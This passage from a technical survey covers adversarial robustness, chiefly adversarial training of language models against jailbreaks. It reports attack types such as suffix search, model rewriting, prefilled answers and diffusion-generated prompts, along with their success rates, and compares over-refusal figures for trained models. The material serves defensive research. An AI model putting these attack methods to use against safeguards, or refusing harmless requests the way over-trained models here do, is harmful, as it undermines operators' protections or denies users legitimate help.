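A statement of a guarantee should include each choice and assumption behind it. The right-hand column of this table lists them for De Palma and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network at the larger radius.

| Part of the guarantee | CIFAR-10 network trained with MTL-IBP |
|---|---|
| Adversarial goal | Any wrong answer |
| Strategy space and radius | Each colour value may change by up to 8/255 |
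| Attacker knowledge | Everything, including all weights, with unlimited computing time |
| Confidence level | 95% for the sampling error; the proof for each picture involves no chance |
| Population | Pictures from the same distribution as the 10,000 test pictures |
| Guaranteed result | At least about 34% of answers right under attack |

The last entry starts from the certified accuracy of about 35% and subtracts a margin for the finite test set. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution, gives a margin of $\sqrt{\log(20)/20{,}000}\approx0.012$, or 1.2 points. The calculation assumes that nobody used the test pictures to choose the network or its settings, and that the verifier has no bugs or rounding errors that affect the result. For a smoothed classifier, the confidence level would also have to account for the chance of overestimating $p$ on each picture.

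## A worked case: training language models against hostile prompts

Companies train their chatbots to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a weapon. Users then look for wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get an answer anyway. Adversarial training against jailbreaks uses the same loop as adversarial training on photographs, but each of the three choices is different.

### Goal, strategy space and knowledge

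The attacker in a jailbreak wants a harmful answer. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) treats prompts simply as triggers for harmful output, whether or not they keep the meaning of an original request. An attack on a photograph, by contrast, counts only if the picture still shows the same thing, so the changes have to stay small.

A model can avoid harmful answers by refusing everything. In classification, the loss rules out a constant answer, because that answer would be wrong for most inputs. In this case, however, the trainer has to add a second term that rewards useful answers to ordinary requests.

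There is also no formula for harm, so testers usually use another language model to grade the answers, and these graders make mistakes. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, read samples by hand and estimated that for some attacks, most of the successes their grader recorded may have been false.

The true strategy space is all text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (the word pieces that a language model reads), there are about $10^{90}$ ways to add just 20 tokens to a request. Text also changes only in whole tokens, so PGD can't search it directly by taking small steps.

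The trainer has the model's weights, so the attack used in training is white-box. Users of a hosted chatbot see only its answers, but anyone who downloads an open model has the weights too.

### An early attempt with human attackers

People can search all text, though slowly. For *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) hired contractors to do this search. Their system had to continue a short story without injuring any of the characters. A language model proposed the next sentence, and a classifier with 304 million parameters rejected sentences that described an injury. The researchers were aiming for high-stakes reliability, which means avoiding even a single catastrophic failure in deployment. In their experiment, an injury that got past the classifier represented such a failure.

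In the first round, contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier accepted. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those passages. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. The researchers retrained the classifier on the new examples after each round.

This training roughly doubled the time that contractors needed to find a new failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. On ordinary, random test data, all versions of the classifier performed about the same. Of 100,033 stories, 2,447 contained an injury, and every version missed two or three of those.

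The classifier also rejected about a quarter of the harmless continuations. This mattered little, because the generator could produce another sentence and readers liked the result about as much. A chatbot can't substitute something else in this way, because users want an answer to the request they made.

Redwood Research, which ran the project, had hoped for a system that never produced text describing an injury, as far as anyone could tell, but the system fell well short of that. The failures the contractors found later were mostly borderline, though the researchers found more blatant ones when they attacked the classifier themselves with different tactics.

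### Moving the attack into the embeddings

Programs can search for hostile prompts faster than people, but still too slowly for a training loop. An earlier method, R2D2, trains on suffixes that such a program finds. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) count 2,570 passes through the network for each attack in R2D2 and 20 in their own method. They estimate that their method reduces the total over all of training by a factor of at least 299.

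The saving comes from changing the strategy space. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and embeddings can change by small amounts, so PGD works on them. Let $E(x)$ be the embeddings of a harmful request $x$, and let $\hat y$ be a harmful answer to it. The attacker adds a change $\delta_i$ to each token's embedding and looks for

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\epsilon\ \text{for all }i}\;\log p_\theta\big(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta\big).$$

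Continuous adversarial training then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\hat y)}\Big[\underbrace{-\log p_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)}_{\text{towards a refusal}}+\underbrace{\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)}_{\text{away from the harmful answer}}\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{(u,v)}\Big[\underbrace{-\log p_\theta(v\mid u)}_{\text{usefulness}}\Big],$$

where $y$ is a refusal and $(u,v)$ is an ordinary request with a good answer. In the experiments, $y$ was always the same short apology, the attack took ten steps, and the radius was 5 to 10% of the average size of an embedding.

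This isn't quite a min-max objective. The attacker only raises the probability of $\hat y$, but the trainer's loss also depends on the refusal $y$. So $\delta^*$ need not be the worst point for the trainer's loss, and Danskin's theorem doesn't strictly justify holding $\delta^*$ fixed.

The second term also has no lower limit. Halving the probability of the harmful answer lowers the loss by 0.69, whether the probability falls from 10% to 5% or from one in a million to one in two million. Training could therefore keep lowering the loss long after the harmful answer had become practically impossible, and so damage the model. Xhonneux and colleagues add cut-offs to the first two terms to prevent this.

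They also propose a variant, CAPO, that needs no data on ordinary requests. It compares the model under attack with the original model and aims to increase the refusal's advantage over the harmful answer by a fixed amount. Increasing the advantage further doesn't improve the training objective, which keeps the model close to the original.

### What the replacement loses

The embedding ball and the set of possible prompts hardly overlap. Every point in the ball has as many tokens as the original request, so the ball excludes longer paraphrases and requests with an added suffix. Most points in the ball match no sequence of tokens, so nobody could type them. The min-max guarantee applies to the ball, so only experiments can show whether the model is also robust to text prompts.

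Some of the robustness gained from training against embedding attacks carries over to text attacks. When Xhonneux and colleagues repeated CAPO training without the attacks, robustness did not improve, so the attacks are necessary for the gain. Across a few versions of one small model, the loss under embedding attacks correlated at 0.99 with the loss under a suffix attack. But attacks in which another language model rewrites the request still often succeeded after continuous training against two of the five models they trained, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B.

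Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a partial explanation. They study linear transformers, much simplified language models that learn to predict a number from the examples in their prompt. They prove an upper bound on the error when an attacker alters the last few examples, and the bound falls as the radius of the embedding perturbations in training grows. The bound also depends on how strongly the embedding step stretches its input in different directions, and is best when no direction is stretched very much or very little. A penalty based on this result improved the balance between robustness and usefulness in tests on six real models. The theorem gives a reason to expect some protection against suffixes, but it doesn't cover attackers who rewrite the whole prompt.

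A model can also learn to refuse requests because of their phrasing rather than their harmfulness, since the harmful requests in the usual training data are mostly blunt commands. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but accepted harmful requests if the user asked politely. Their own models showed some of the same dependence.

Earlier tests had missed this because they measured safety with the chat template, the markers that mark a prompt as part of a conversation, and usefulness largely without it. The R2D2 model refused too much with the template and answered well without it, so it looked both safe and useful even though it was not both under the same conditions.

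### Perturbing hidden layers

Latent adversarial training attacks the network's activations instead of its input. If $f_\theta$ is the part of the network before some layer and $g_\theta$ the part after it, the attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the activations $f_\theta(x)$, and the trainer adjusts the weights so that $g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta)$ still gives a refusal. Later layers represent text more abstractly, so Sheshadri and colleagues hoped that one perturbation there would correspond to many different wordings of an attack.

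They attacked four layers at once, each with its own radius, and only at the prompt's positions. To keep the model useful, they penalised changes in its predictions on ordinary conversations. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The last column shows the results of combining refusal training with attacks on the embeddings and the hidden layers.

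| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model rewrites the request | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Attacker supplies the start of the answer | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| Search for a suffix | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many examples in a long prompt, plus a suffix | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

The combination needed nine times as much computation as refusal training and lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 63.8% to 61.3%. The researchers still found jailbreaks by hand.

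### A ball around each paraphrase

If the ball around a request contains no paraphrases, a trainer can put a ball around each paraphrase. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, use the strategy space

$$S(x)=\big\{E(x')+\delta:\;x'\in\mathcal R(x),\;\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon\big\},$$

where $\mathcal R(x)$ contains persuasive rewordings of the request by another language model. Half of the training batches use these, and the other half use the ball around the plain request.

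They judged the result by the share of harmful requests for which at least one of seven attacks succeeded. The table shows this share for Zephyr-7B, a model with little safety training of its own. The last column shows how many of the 250 harmless requests in XSTest, a test for over-refusal, each model answered.

| Strategy space in training | At least one attack succeeds | Harmless requests answered |
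|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 100% | 98.8% |
| Ball around the request | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Paraphrases | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Either a paraphrase or the ball | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| Ball around a paraphrase | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| The same, plus some searched suffixes | 7.5% | 56.4% |

Each kind of change protects poorly alone, but the two work much better together. Training cost about \$11, compared with \$20 for continuous training and \$192 for R2D2. Adding searched suffixes raised the cost to \$80. The attacks need to be updated as the model changes. Preparing them all in advance on the original model roughly doubled the attack success rate, from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr-7B and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama-3-8B.

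Over-refusal was worse on Llama-3-8B. Before training it answered 98% of the XSTest requests, and afterwards only 40%.

These tests used 40 harmful requests, so the difference between 22.5% and 15% is three requests. Results also vary by chance when the attacks are repeated. When Dékány and colleagues attacked one continuously trained model three times, at least one attack succeeded on 70%, 40% and 55% of requests. The three results for their own method were between 12.5% and 17.5%, so its large advantage over continuous training is reliable, but much smaller differences between methods may be due to chance.

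### Better coverage of prompts

Adversarially trained models can still fail when a user translates a harmful request or puts it in the past tense. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues split the error under attack into two parts. The first is a poor local maximum, which is the familiar attack gap. The second is poor coverage, where a small, fixed set of training prompts doesn't represent the harmful prompts people might write. They trace such failures to poor coverage, which continuous training doesn't address.

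Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training, draws new prompts from a diffusion language model. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it produces an answer to a given prompt. A diffusion language model can fill in missing text anywhere. The trainer can therefore fix a harmful answer and have the model write prompts that might have led to it. With $q(x\mid\hat y)$ for the distribution of these prompts, the objective is

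$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat y}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q(x\mid\hat y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\,\big\{\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta)\big\}\Big]+\lambda K(\theta),$$

where $K(\theta)$ is the KL divergence between the original model's answers to ordinary requests and the new model's.

For each harmful behaviour in the training set, the researchers generated 1,000 prompts, tried them on the model they wanted to protect, and kept the 16 that worked best, which gave 1,600 prompts in total. The continuous attack on each prompt took 20 steps for Llama-3-8B and 40 for Qwen2.5-14B, with a radius of ten million, which is too large to limit the attack in practice. The strategy space is therefore whatever the attack can reach in that many steps, and nobody can define it without referring to the attack.

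Hu and colleagues also prove a bound. If the loss lies between $-M$ and $M$, and the diffusion model's prompts differ from natural harmful prompts by an average total variation distance of $\tau$, then

$$|R_{\text{natural}}(\theta)-R_{\text{diffusion}}(\theta)|\le 2M\tau.$$

Two such losses can never differ by more than $2M$, so the bound is informative only if $\tau$ is well below 1, and the paper doesn't measure $\tau$. Keeping the best 16 prompts out of 1,000 also changes the distribution to which the bound applies. The risk on the left-hand side is an average over natural prompts, whereas a determined attacker may use a very unusual one. Because of these limits, the case for the method rests on its experiments rather than on the bound.

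The table gives attack success rates in per cent on Llama-3-8B for 100 harmful behaviours. "Any" is the percentage of behaviours for which at least one of the five attacks succeeds. The MixAT model is the version with searched suffixes.

| Training | Suffix search | Rewriting by another model | Random variations | Repeated plain request | Diffusion prompts | Any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 |
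| Continuous | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| Latent | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 |
| MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 |
| Distributional | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 |

The ablation in the fifth row supports the split into two errors. Training on diffusion prompts without perturbing them protects against other diffusion prompts, but random variations in spelling and word order still succeed for 88% of behaviours. Continuous training is instead weak against diffusion prompts, and only the combination does reasonably well in every column.

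The improvement from 77% to 36% depends entirely on the diffusion prompts, which come from the same method that generated the winning model's training prompts. On the other four attacks, continuous and distributional training perform about equally, with rates that add up to 17 and 18 points. MixAT's add up to 10, so without the diffusion prompts its "any" rate would be at most 10%. Dékány and colleagues had measured 15% for the same MixAT model with their own attacks, and the diffusion prompts account for the rise from there to 77%.

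The new attack may still be a real danger. Diffusion prompts written for Llama-3-8B worked on five other models more often than searched suffixes or random variations did, which suggests that they exploit something the models share. Training on more prompts improved robustness to the attack, which succeeded 54% of the time with one training prompt per behaviour and 22% with 16. At equal helpfulness, training on the 16 best prompts gave 78% robustness, while training on the 16 worst gave 39%. A fairer comparison would use hostile prompts from a source that none of the methods had trained on, such as the translations and past-tense requests that motivated the work, but the tests don't include these.

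On Qwen2.5-14B, the "any" rate was 93% for continuous training, 75% for MixAT and 18% for the new method. On Llama-3-8B, the continuous and distributional versions both lowered the XSTest score from 66.0% to 46.4%. Dékány and colleagues scored the same original model at 98%, so XSTest figures are comparable only within a study.

### More weight on the hardest examples

A trainer can also keep the existing prompts and attacks and change how much each example counts. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called WARDEN. The attacker first perturbs each prompt, as before, and then reweights the examples within a KL ball. The trainer minimises the KL dual of the losses under attack. In the log-sum-exp term, it adds a small constant to the dual parameter $\gamma$ to keep the weights from becoming too extreme.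 One version of WARDEN learns $\gamma$ slowly alongside the model, and the other recomputes the best $\gamma$ for every batch.

The table compares base methods with and without WARDEN. Attack success is an average over four attacks, and the harmless queries are 40 simple ones that Xhonneux and colleagues wrote.

| Model and base method | Version | Attack success | Harmless queries answered |
|---|---|---|---|
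| Mistral-7B, CAPO | recomputed $\gamma$ | 44.1% → 20.6% | 97.5% → 95% |
| Mistral-7B, continuous | recomputed $\gamma$ | 10.0% → 5.8% | 100% → 95% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | recomputed $\gamma$ | 22.6% → 12.1% | 97.5% → 47.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, continuous | learned $\gamma$ | 6.3% → 0% | 100% → 65% |
| Llama-3-8B, continuous | recomputed $\gamma$ | 6.3% → 4.5% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, MixAT | learned $\gamma$ | 3.1% → 1.3% | 90% → 100% |

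The largest gain, on Mistral-7B with CAPO, starts from a weak baseline. Plain continuous training on the same model has an attack success rate of 10.0%, half that of CAPO with WARDEN. The two cases with heavy over-refusal show why both columns matter. Few users would accept a model that refuses 35% of simple harmless queries, even with an attack success rate of 0%. The recomputed version on the same model answered every query, but it lowered attack success only from 6.3% to 4.5%.

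Reweighting can hurt if its strength is poorly chosen. On Mistral-7B with CAPO, holding $\gamma$ fixed at 5 gave a success rate of 53.6%, worse than no reweighting. The best radius was about 0.1, and larger ones did worse, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to too much weight on a few hard examples. Like any attacker in a divergence ball, WARDEN's can't add prompts that are missing from the training data, so WARDEN would not have helped against diffusion prompts unless the data already included something like them.

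### Comparing the two studies

Distributional Adversarial Training and WARDEN change different parts of the objective, so a trainer could use both. Their results don't show which works better, because the tests differ in almost every way.

| | Distributional Adversarial Training | WARDEN |
|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | 8 and 14 billion parameters | 7 and 8 billion parameters |
| Harmful behaviours tested | 100 | 40 |
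| Attacks | 5, including diffusion prompts | 4, without diffusion prompts |
| Headline measure | Any attack succeeds | Average over attacks |
| Test of over-refusal | XSTest, with requests that look risky | Simple harmless queries |

Averaging success rates across attacks makes a defence look stronger than it is when the attacker can choose the attack. The 20.6% average for Mistral-7B includes a 32.5% success rate for plain harmful requests with no jailbreak, so an attacker who can choose would succeed at least that often. The simple queries are also a lenient test of whether a model answers harmless requests. Dékány and colleagues' Llama-3-8B model with searched suffixes answered 92.5% of them but only 47.6% of the XSTest requests.

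A fall from 77% to 36% on 100 behaviours is far too large to be chance. With only 40 behaviours, each counts for 2.5 points on a given attack, and MixAT's improvement on Llama-3-8B comes from three behaviours on a single attack. A success rate of zero on 40 behaviours is also weak evidence, because even if they were a random sample, the true rate could be as high as 7% at 95% confidence. In tests by Dékány and colleagues, attacks that all failed against their Zephyr model on 40 behaviours succeeded on 6.7% of a larger set of 240.

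It is uncertain how far the results extend to larger models. MixAT kept its advantage at 32 billion parameters. At least one attack succeeded for 7.5% of requests after MixAT training, compared with 82.5% after continuous training. Neither of the two newer methods has a result at that size.

Both studies also used fixed sets of attacks that nobody had adapted to the finished defence. Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attackers beat most language-model defences, so the attack success rates here are best read as lower limits on what a determined attacker could achieve.

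## Outside the strategy space, and how large to make it

Adversarial training protected chatbots against most of the familiar jailbreaks, but prompts from a diffusion model still worked. This can happen whenever an attack or a change in conditions falls outside the trainer's chosen set. A larger set covers more of these possibilities, but it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### A bound for unforeseen attacks

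Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, study a trainer who prepares for the changes in a set $S(x)$ and then meets an attacker with a larger set $T(x)$ that contains it. The loss that the trainer fails to anticipate has two parts:

$$L_T(f)-\hat L_S(f)=\big(L_T(f)-L_S(f)\big)+\big(L_S(f)-\hat L_S(f)\big).$$

Here $L_T$ and $L_S$ are the expected losses under the worst change in each set, and $\hat L_S$ is the training loss under attack. More data shrinks the second part, which is the usual sampling gap, but not the first, because the trainer attacks every example only with changes in $S$.

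To bound the first part, they split the network into a feature extractor $h$ and a final classifier, and measure how far an attacker can move the features:

$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x',x''\in N(x)}\|h(x')-h(x'')\|_2\Big].$$

They call this the variation over the set $N$, and prove that

$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\;\le\;\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T),$$

where $\rho$ limits how fast the loss can change with the classifier's output and $\sigma$ limits how fast that output can change with the features. The proof compares the attacker's worst point in $T(x)$ with a point in $S(x)$. Both lie in $T(x)$, so their features can't differ by more than the variation allows.

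A trainer who doesn't know $T$ can't compute $V(h,T)$, so the bound is useful in training only if small variation over $S$ guarantees small variation over $T$. Dai and colleagues call this link an expansion function. They prove that one exists for norm balls if the features are linear and satisfy a condition on how unevenly they stretch the input. With linear features, doubling the radius doubles the variation. A nonlinear feature can stay constant inside a small ball and jump just beyond it, so low variation over $S$ doesn't guarantee low variation over $T$.

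For neural networks, they could only measure the link. Across 315 saved versions of a network for CIFAR-10, doubling the max-norm radius from 8/255 to 16/255 multiplied the variation by at most 1.72. But adding max-norm changes of up to 8/255 to a Euclidean ball of radius 0.5 multiplied it by as much as 16.

The bound suggests adding the variation over $S$ to the training loss as a penalty. The table shows how this penalty affected a network's accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10. In the last three columns, the attacker may use the training attack or the additional ones.

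| Training | Unaltered pictures | Training attack | Larger radius | Spatial warps | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-norm, 8/255 | 82.8 | 47.5 | 28.1 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| The same with the penalty | 72.9 | 48.8 | 33.7 | 18.6 | 12.6 |
| Euclidean, 0.5 | 88.5 | 66.7 | 34.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| The same with the penalty | 85.2 | 67.4 | 40.7 | 34.4 | 11.8 |

Without the penalty, small warps fool both networks on almost every picture. The penalty helps, but an attacker who can choose among all the attacks still succeeds on about 88% of pictures. With the penalty, the max-norm network gains 10 points under the combined attacks but loses 10 on unaltered pictures, while the Euclidean network gains 11 and loses only 3.

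The penalty looks better when combined with a strategy space based on perceptual distance. At a radius of 0.5, it raised accuracy against a combination of four attacks from 2.1% to 24.9%. Doubling the radius without the penalty achieved a similar 27.8%, but accuracy on unaltered pictures was 71.6% instead of 85.1%. Dai and colleagues warn that the bound can be quite loose, so it isn't suitable for predicting the loss under a particular unforeseen attack.

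### The same attack at another radius

The simplest way for an attacker to leave the set is to make a larger change of the same kind. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained copies of one network at five max-norm radii and tested each copy at all five. These are the percentage accuracies on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack.

| Training radius | Test at 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
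|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.1 | 57.9 | 8.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 1/255 | 93.1 | 86.8 | 76.8 | 51.0 | 20.5 |
| 2/255 | 91.1 | 85.8 | 79.3 | 61.4 | 28.7 |
| 4/255 | 88.5 | 83.9 | 78.6 | 65.5 | 36.6 |
| 8/255 | 84.1 | 80.3 | 75.8 | 65.7 | 43.1 |

Robustness declines gradually beyond the training radius. The network trained at 4/255 still gets 36.6% right at 8/255, only 6.5 points below the network trained at that radius. Training at too large a radius is also a mistake. The network trained at 8/255 is safe to use against smaller attacks, since its strategy space contains them, but at 1/255 it makes about 50% more mistakes than the network trained at 1/255.

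Hou and Liu propose a single network that takes the radius as an extra input, which adds 4.6% to its parameters. When they gave it the correct radius on CIFAR-10, it beat the best of the five networks at every radius except zero. In one of their other tests, on Tiny-ImageNet at 8/255, a wider version got 21.8% right and the specialist got 39.6%. Somebody also has to tell the network which radius to expect. A trainer who can't know this could draw a random radius for each attack during training. On CIFAR-10 that gave 87.6% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 39.2% at 8/255, between the results in the last two rows of the table.

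### A different class of attack

Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, tested how well a spam filter resists alterations it wasn't trained on. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model, on ordinary text messages and on spam with two kinds of alteration, inserted extra characters and inserted invisible ones. They attacked this filter with seven other alterations and compared it with a filter trained on all nine.

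Five of the seven, such as deleting letters, swapping them or adding spaces, were similar to inserting characters. Against these the filter was never more than 2.3 percentage points behind the fully trained one, and against two of them it was slightly ahead. The gap was 19.8 points for homoglyphs, which are characters from another alphabet that look the same to a reader, such as a Cyrillic "а" in place of a Latin one. The filter caught 79.7% of spam containing them, while the fully trained filter caught 99.5%. Training on the two other alterations had still helped, since BERT without any adversarial training caught only 41.3%.

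Salman and colleagues conclude that robustness carries over within a class of attack but not reliably between classes. This is a reason for a trainer with a limited budget to cover many classes with one or two attacks each instead of collecting more attacks of a known class. Broader coverage still doesn't help with a class nobody has thought of. The fully trained filter, for example, does well on homoglyphs because the researchers knew to include them.

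### Go programs that trained against a known attack

KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent that learned to beat it with the cyclic attack, which exploits KataGo's misjudgement of groups of stones that form a loop. One of the paper's authors, an expert player, learned to carry out the attack without a computer and beat several superhuman programs with it.

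KataGo's developers responded with a form of adversarial training. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions based on the attack. The share grew to a few tenths of a per cent as online players found more such positions.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes new opponents trained against the improved networks. One won 91% of its games against the strongest network from the end of 2023 by repeatedly getting KataGo to give away two stones, a trick unrelated to loops. KataGo was searching 512 positions per move in those games, and the trick worked less well when it searched many more. Another opponent used a cyclic attack to win 56% of its games against a network from May 2024 that searched 65,536 positions per move.

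So KataGo remained vulnerable to the class of attack it had trained on, as well as to a new one. The hand-written positions covered only some of the loops that an opponent can build, which is the same coverage problem the chatbots had. Giving such positions a much larger share of the training might have worked better.

### Natural shifts

Natural shifts often leave the set as well. Group DRO controls the loss in every mixture of the training environments, but a new hospital is unlikely to be a mixture of the old ones. Let $T$ now stand for the new environment and $T^*$ for the mixture closest to it. Then

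$$R_T(f)\;\le\;\max_e R_e(f)+d(T,T^*),$$

where $d$ is the largest difference in risk that any model in the class shows between the two distributions. The first term bounds the risk in $T^*$, and going from there to $T$ adds at most $d$. Zou and Liu (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Out-of-distribution Generalization Models*, prove a related bound for risk under attack, which starts from the average training loss and contains the same kind of distance term. For Model B from the first section, the guarantee of 12% becomes 12% plus $d$. The trainer can't measure $d$ before seeing the new environment, and minimising the worst training loss does nothing to reduce it.

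This makes the results on natural shifts less surprising. In 2021 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a set of tests called DomainBed to compare methods for such shifts under equal conditions. None of the specialised methods did better than ERM, as Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. A later benchmark by Ye and colleagues, OoD-Bench, separates two kinds of shift. In a diversity shift, an irrelevant feature takes new values, for instance when a model trained on photographs and cartoons is tested on sketches. In a correlation shift, the feature's values stay the same but their link to the right answer changes, as with the coloured digits. Methods that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other.

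Xin and colleagues used two tests of each kind. The table shows percentage accuracy in environments that were not in the training data.

| Method | Coloured digits (correlation) | Objects in context (correlation) | Art styles (diversity) | Wildlife cameras (diversity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 58.5 | 72.1 | 81.5 | 42.6 |
| Group DRO | 61.2 | 71.0 | 80.4 | 36.8 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.2 | 73.3 | 81.1 | 42.0 |
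| Adversarial training, per input | 57.9 | 70.5 | 82.0 | 42.6 |
| Sinha and colleagues' method | 57.9 | 68.2 | 80.4 | 26.1 |
| Adversarial training, per environment | 68.4 | 72.6 | 82.0 | 42.7 |

Group DRO is more accurate than ERM only on the digits, and it is almost 6 points less accurate on the wildlife pictures. Ordinary adversarial training makes little difference. These figures are average accuracies in new environments, so they don't contradict group DRO's good results on the worst of several known groups.

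The method in the last row comes from a connection that Xin and colleagues found between adversarial training and invariant risk minimisation (IRM). IRM looks for features on which one and the same classifier is best in every training environment. In practice, it adds a penalty to the average loss. For small changes, adversarial training also amounts to a penalty, and the two can be compared directly:

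| Method | Penalty, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training, per input | $\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla_x\ell\rVert\big]$ |
| Adversarial training, per environment | $\big\lVert\mathbb{E}_e[\nabla_x\ell]\big\rVert$ |
| IRM | $\Big(\tfrac{\partial}{\partial w}R_e(w f)\big|_{w=1}\Big)^2$ |

The IRM penalty measures how much an environment's average loss changes when the network's output is multiplied by a number $w$ close to 1. In a network of linear layers and ReLUs without bias terms, multiplying every input by $w$ has the same effect. In such a network, IRM therefore penalises sensitivity to scaling all of an environment's inputs by the same factor, while the per-environment attack penalises sensitivity to shifting them all by the same amount.

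Sharing one change across an environment matters because the gradients of single pictures point in different directions and partly cancel when averaged. The average mostly keeps what the pictures have in common, such as the green of the grass in photographs from a meadow. Attacking that common part teaches the network to ignore the background. This gained 10 points over ERM on the coloured digits but at most half a point on the other three tests, so the method has a clear advantage only where the misleading feature is as simple as a colour.

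### What NIST's proof says about fixed defences

On 9 June 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, announced a mathematical proof that no fixed set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every hostile prompt. The proof, from Apostol Vassilev's paper *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), adapts Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The paper proves a narrower claim than the one NIST announced.

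The theorem is about a checker, a fixed program that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof the program can verify. Let $x$ be a prompt that the policy blocks, and consider the statement "every program that outputs $x$ is longer than $n$ bits". Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since the policy blocks infinitely many prompts, the statement is true for infinitely many of them.

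Suppose someone writes a program that searches all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts the statement for some $x$, then outputs that $x$. The only part of the program that depends on $n$ is the number itself, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits to write down. For large $n$ the program is far shorter than $n$ bits, yet it outputs a prompt that supposedly no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker never accepts the statement for any blocked prompt, although the statement is true for infinitely many of them.

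Every fixed checker therefore misses some truth about the prompts that the policy blocks. But that truth concerns the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, which has no bearing on whether the prompt is harmful or gets past the filter. A filter also doesn't need a proof to block a prompt. For example, a filter that rejects every prompt is fixed and finite, and nothing harmful gets past it. Vassilev also states that some prompts will evade any policy, but doesn't derive this separately.

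A second theorem covers real systems, which accept prompts only up to some length. Its proof allows for the statement being false for every blocked prompt, in which case the checker is correct not to accept it.

The broader claim may still be true of every chatbot useful enough to deploy. The evidence for it is experimental and includes the adaptive attacks that beat most language-model defences. Neither theorem conflicts with the certificates for image classifiers, which cover a precisely defined set of changes to each input.

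NIST recommends that organisations keep searching for new hostile prompts, update their guardrails against each one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks too expensive for attackers. This advice is sensible even without the theorem, though KataGo shows that an update against a known attack may not stop even that attack.

### What a larger set costs

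Robustness can reduce accuracy even with unlimited data. Tsipras and colleagues proved this in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) with an example in which each input has one strong number, which indicates the right answer, say, 95% of the time, and many weak ones. Each weak number is only slightly informative, but together they are almost always right. The attacker can't change the strong number, but can shift every weak one enough to make it point to the wrong answer.

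The strong number is wrong on 5% of inputs, so a classifier with 99% accuracy can fail on at most a fifth of those. When the strong and weak numbers disagree, it therefore follows the weak ones at least 80% of the time. On the 95% of inputs where the strong number is right, the attacker can make the weak ones wrong, and the classifier will then be right at most 20% of the time. Where the strong number is already wrong, the attacker makes the weak ones wrong too, which can't help the classifier. Accuracy under attack is thus at most about $0.95\times0.2=19\%$. A classifier that uses only the strong number gets 95% right with or without an attack.

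In Hou and Liu's tests on real pictures, training at a radius of 8/255 instead of 0 lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 11 points on CIFAR-10, 20 on CIFAR-100 and 9 on Tiny-ImageNet. A wider network had similar losses of 9, 18 and 10 points. Most of the loss comes from the larger radii. Training at 1/255 lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures by 2 points and raised accuracy against attacks of that size by 29. On Tiny-ImageNet, the loss was 0.2 points and the gain was 18.

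These networks trained only on the standard data. The leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, which trained with far more data and computation, loses much less accuracy at the same radius, so some of the loss comes from limited data and computation.

### Choosing the radius

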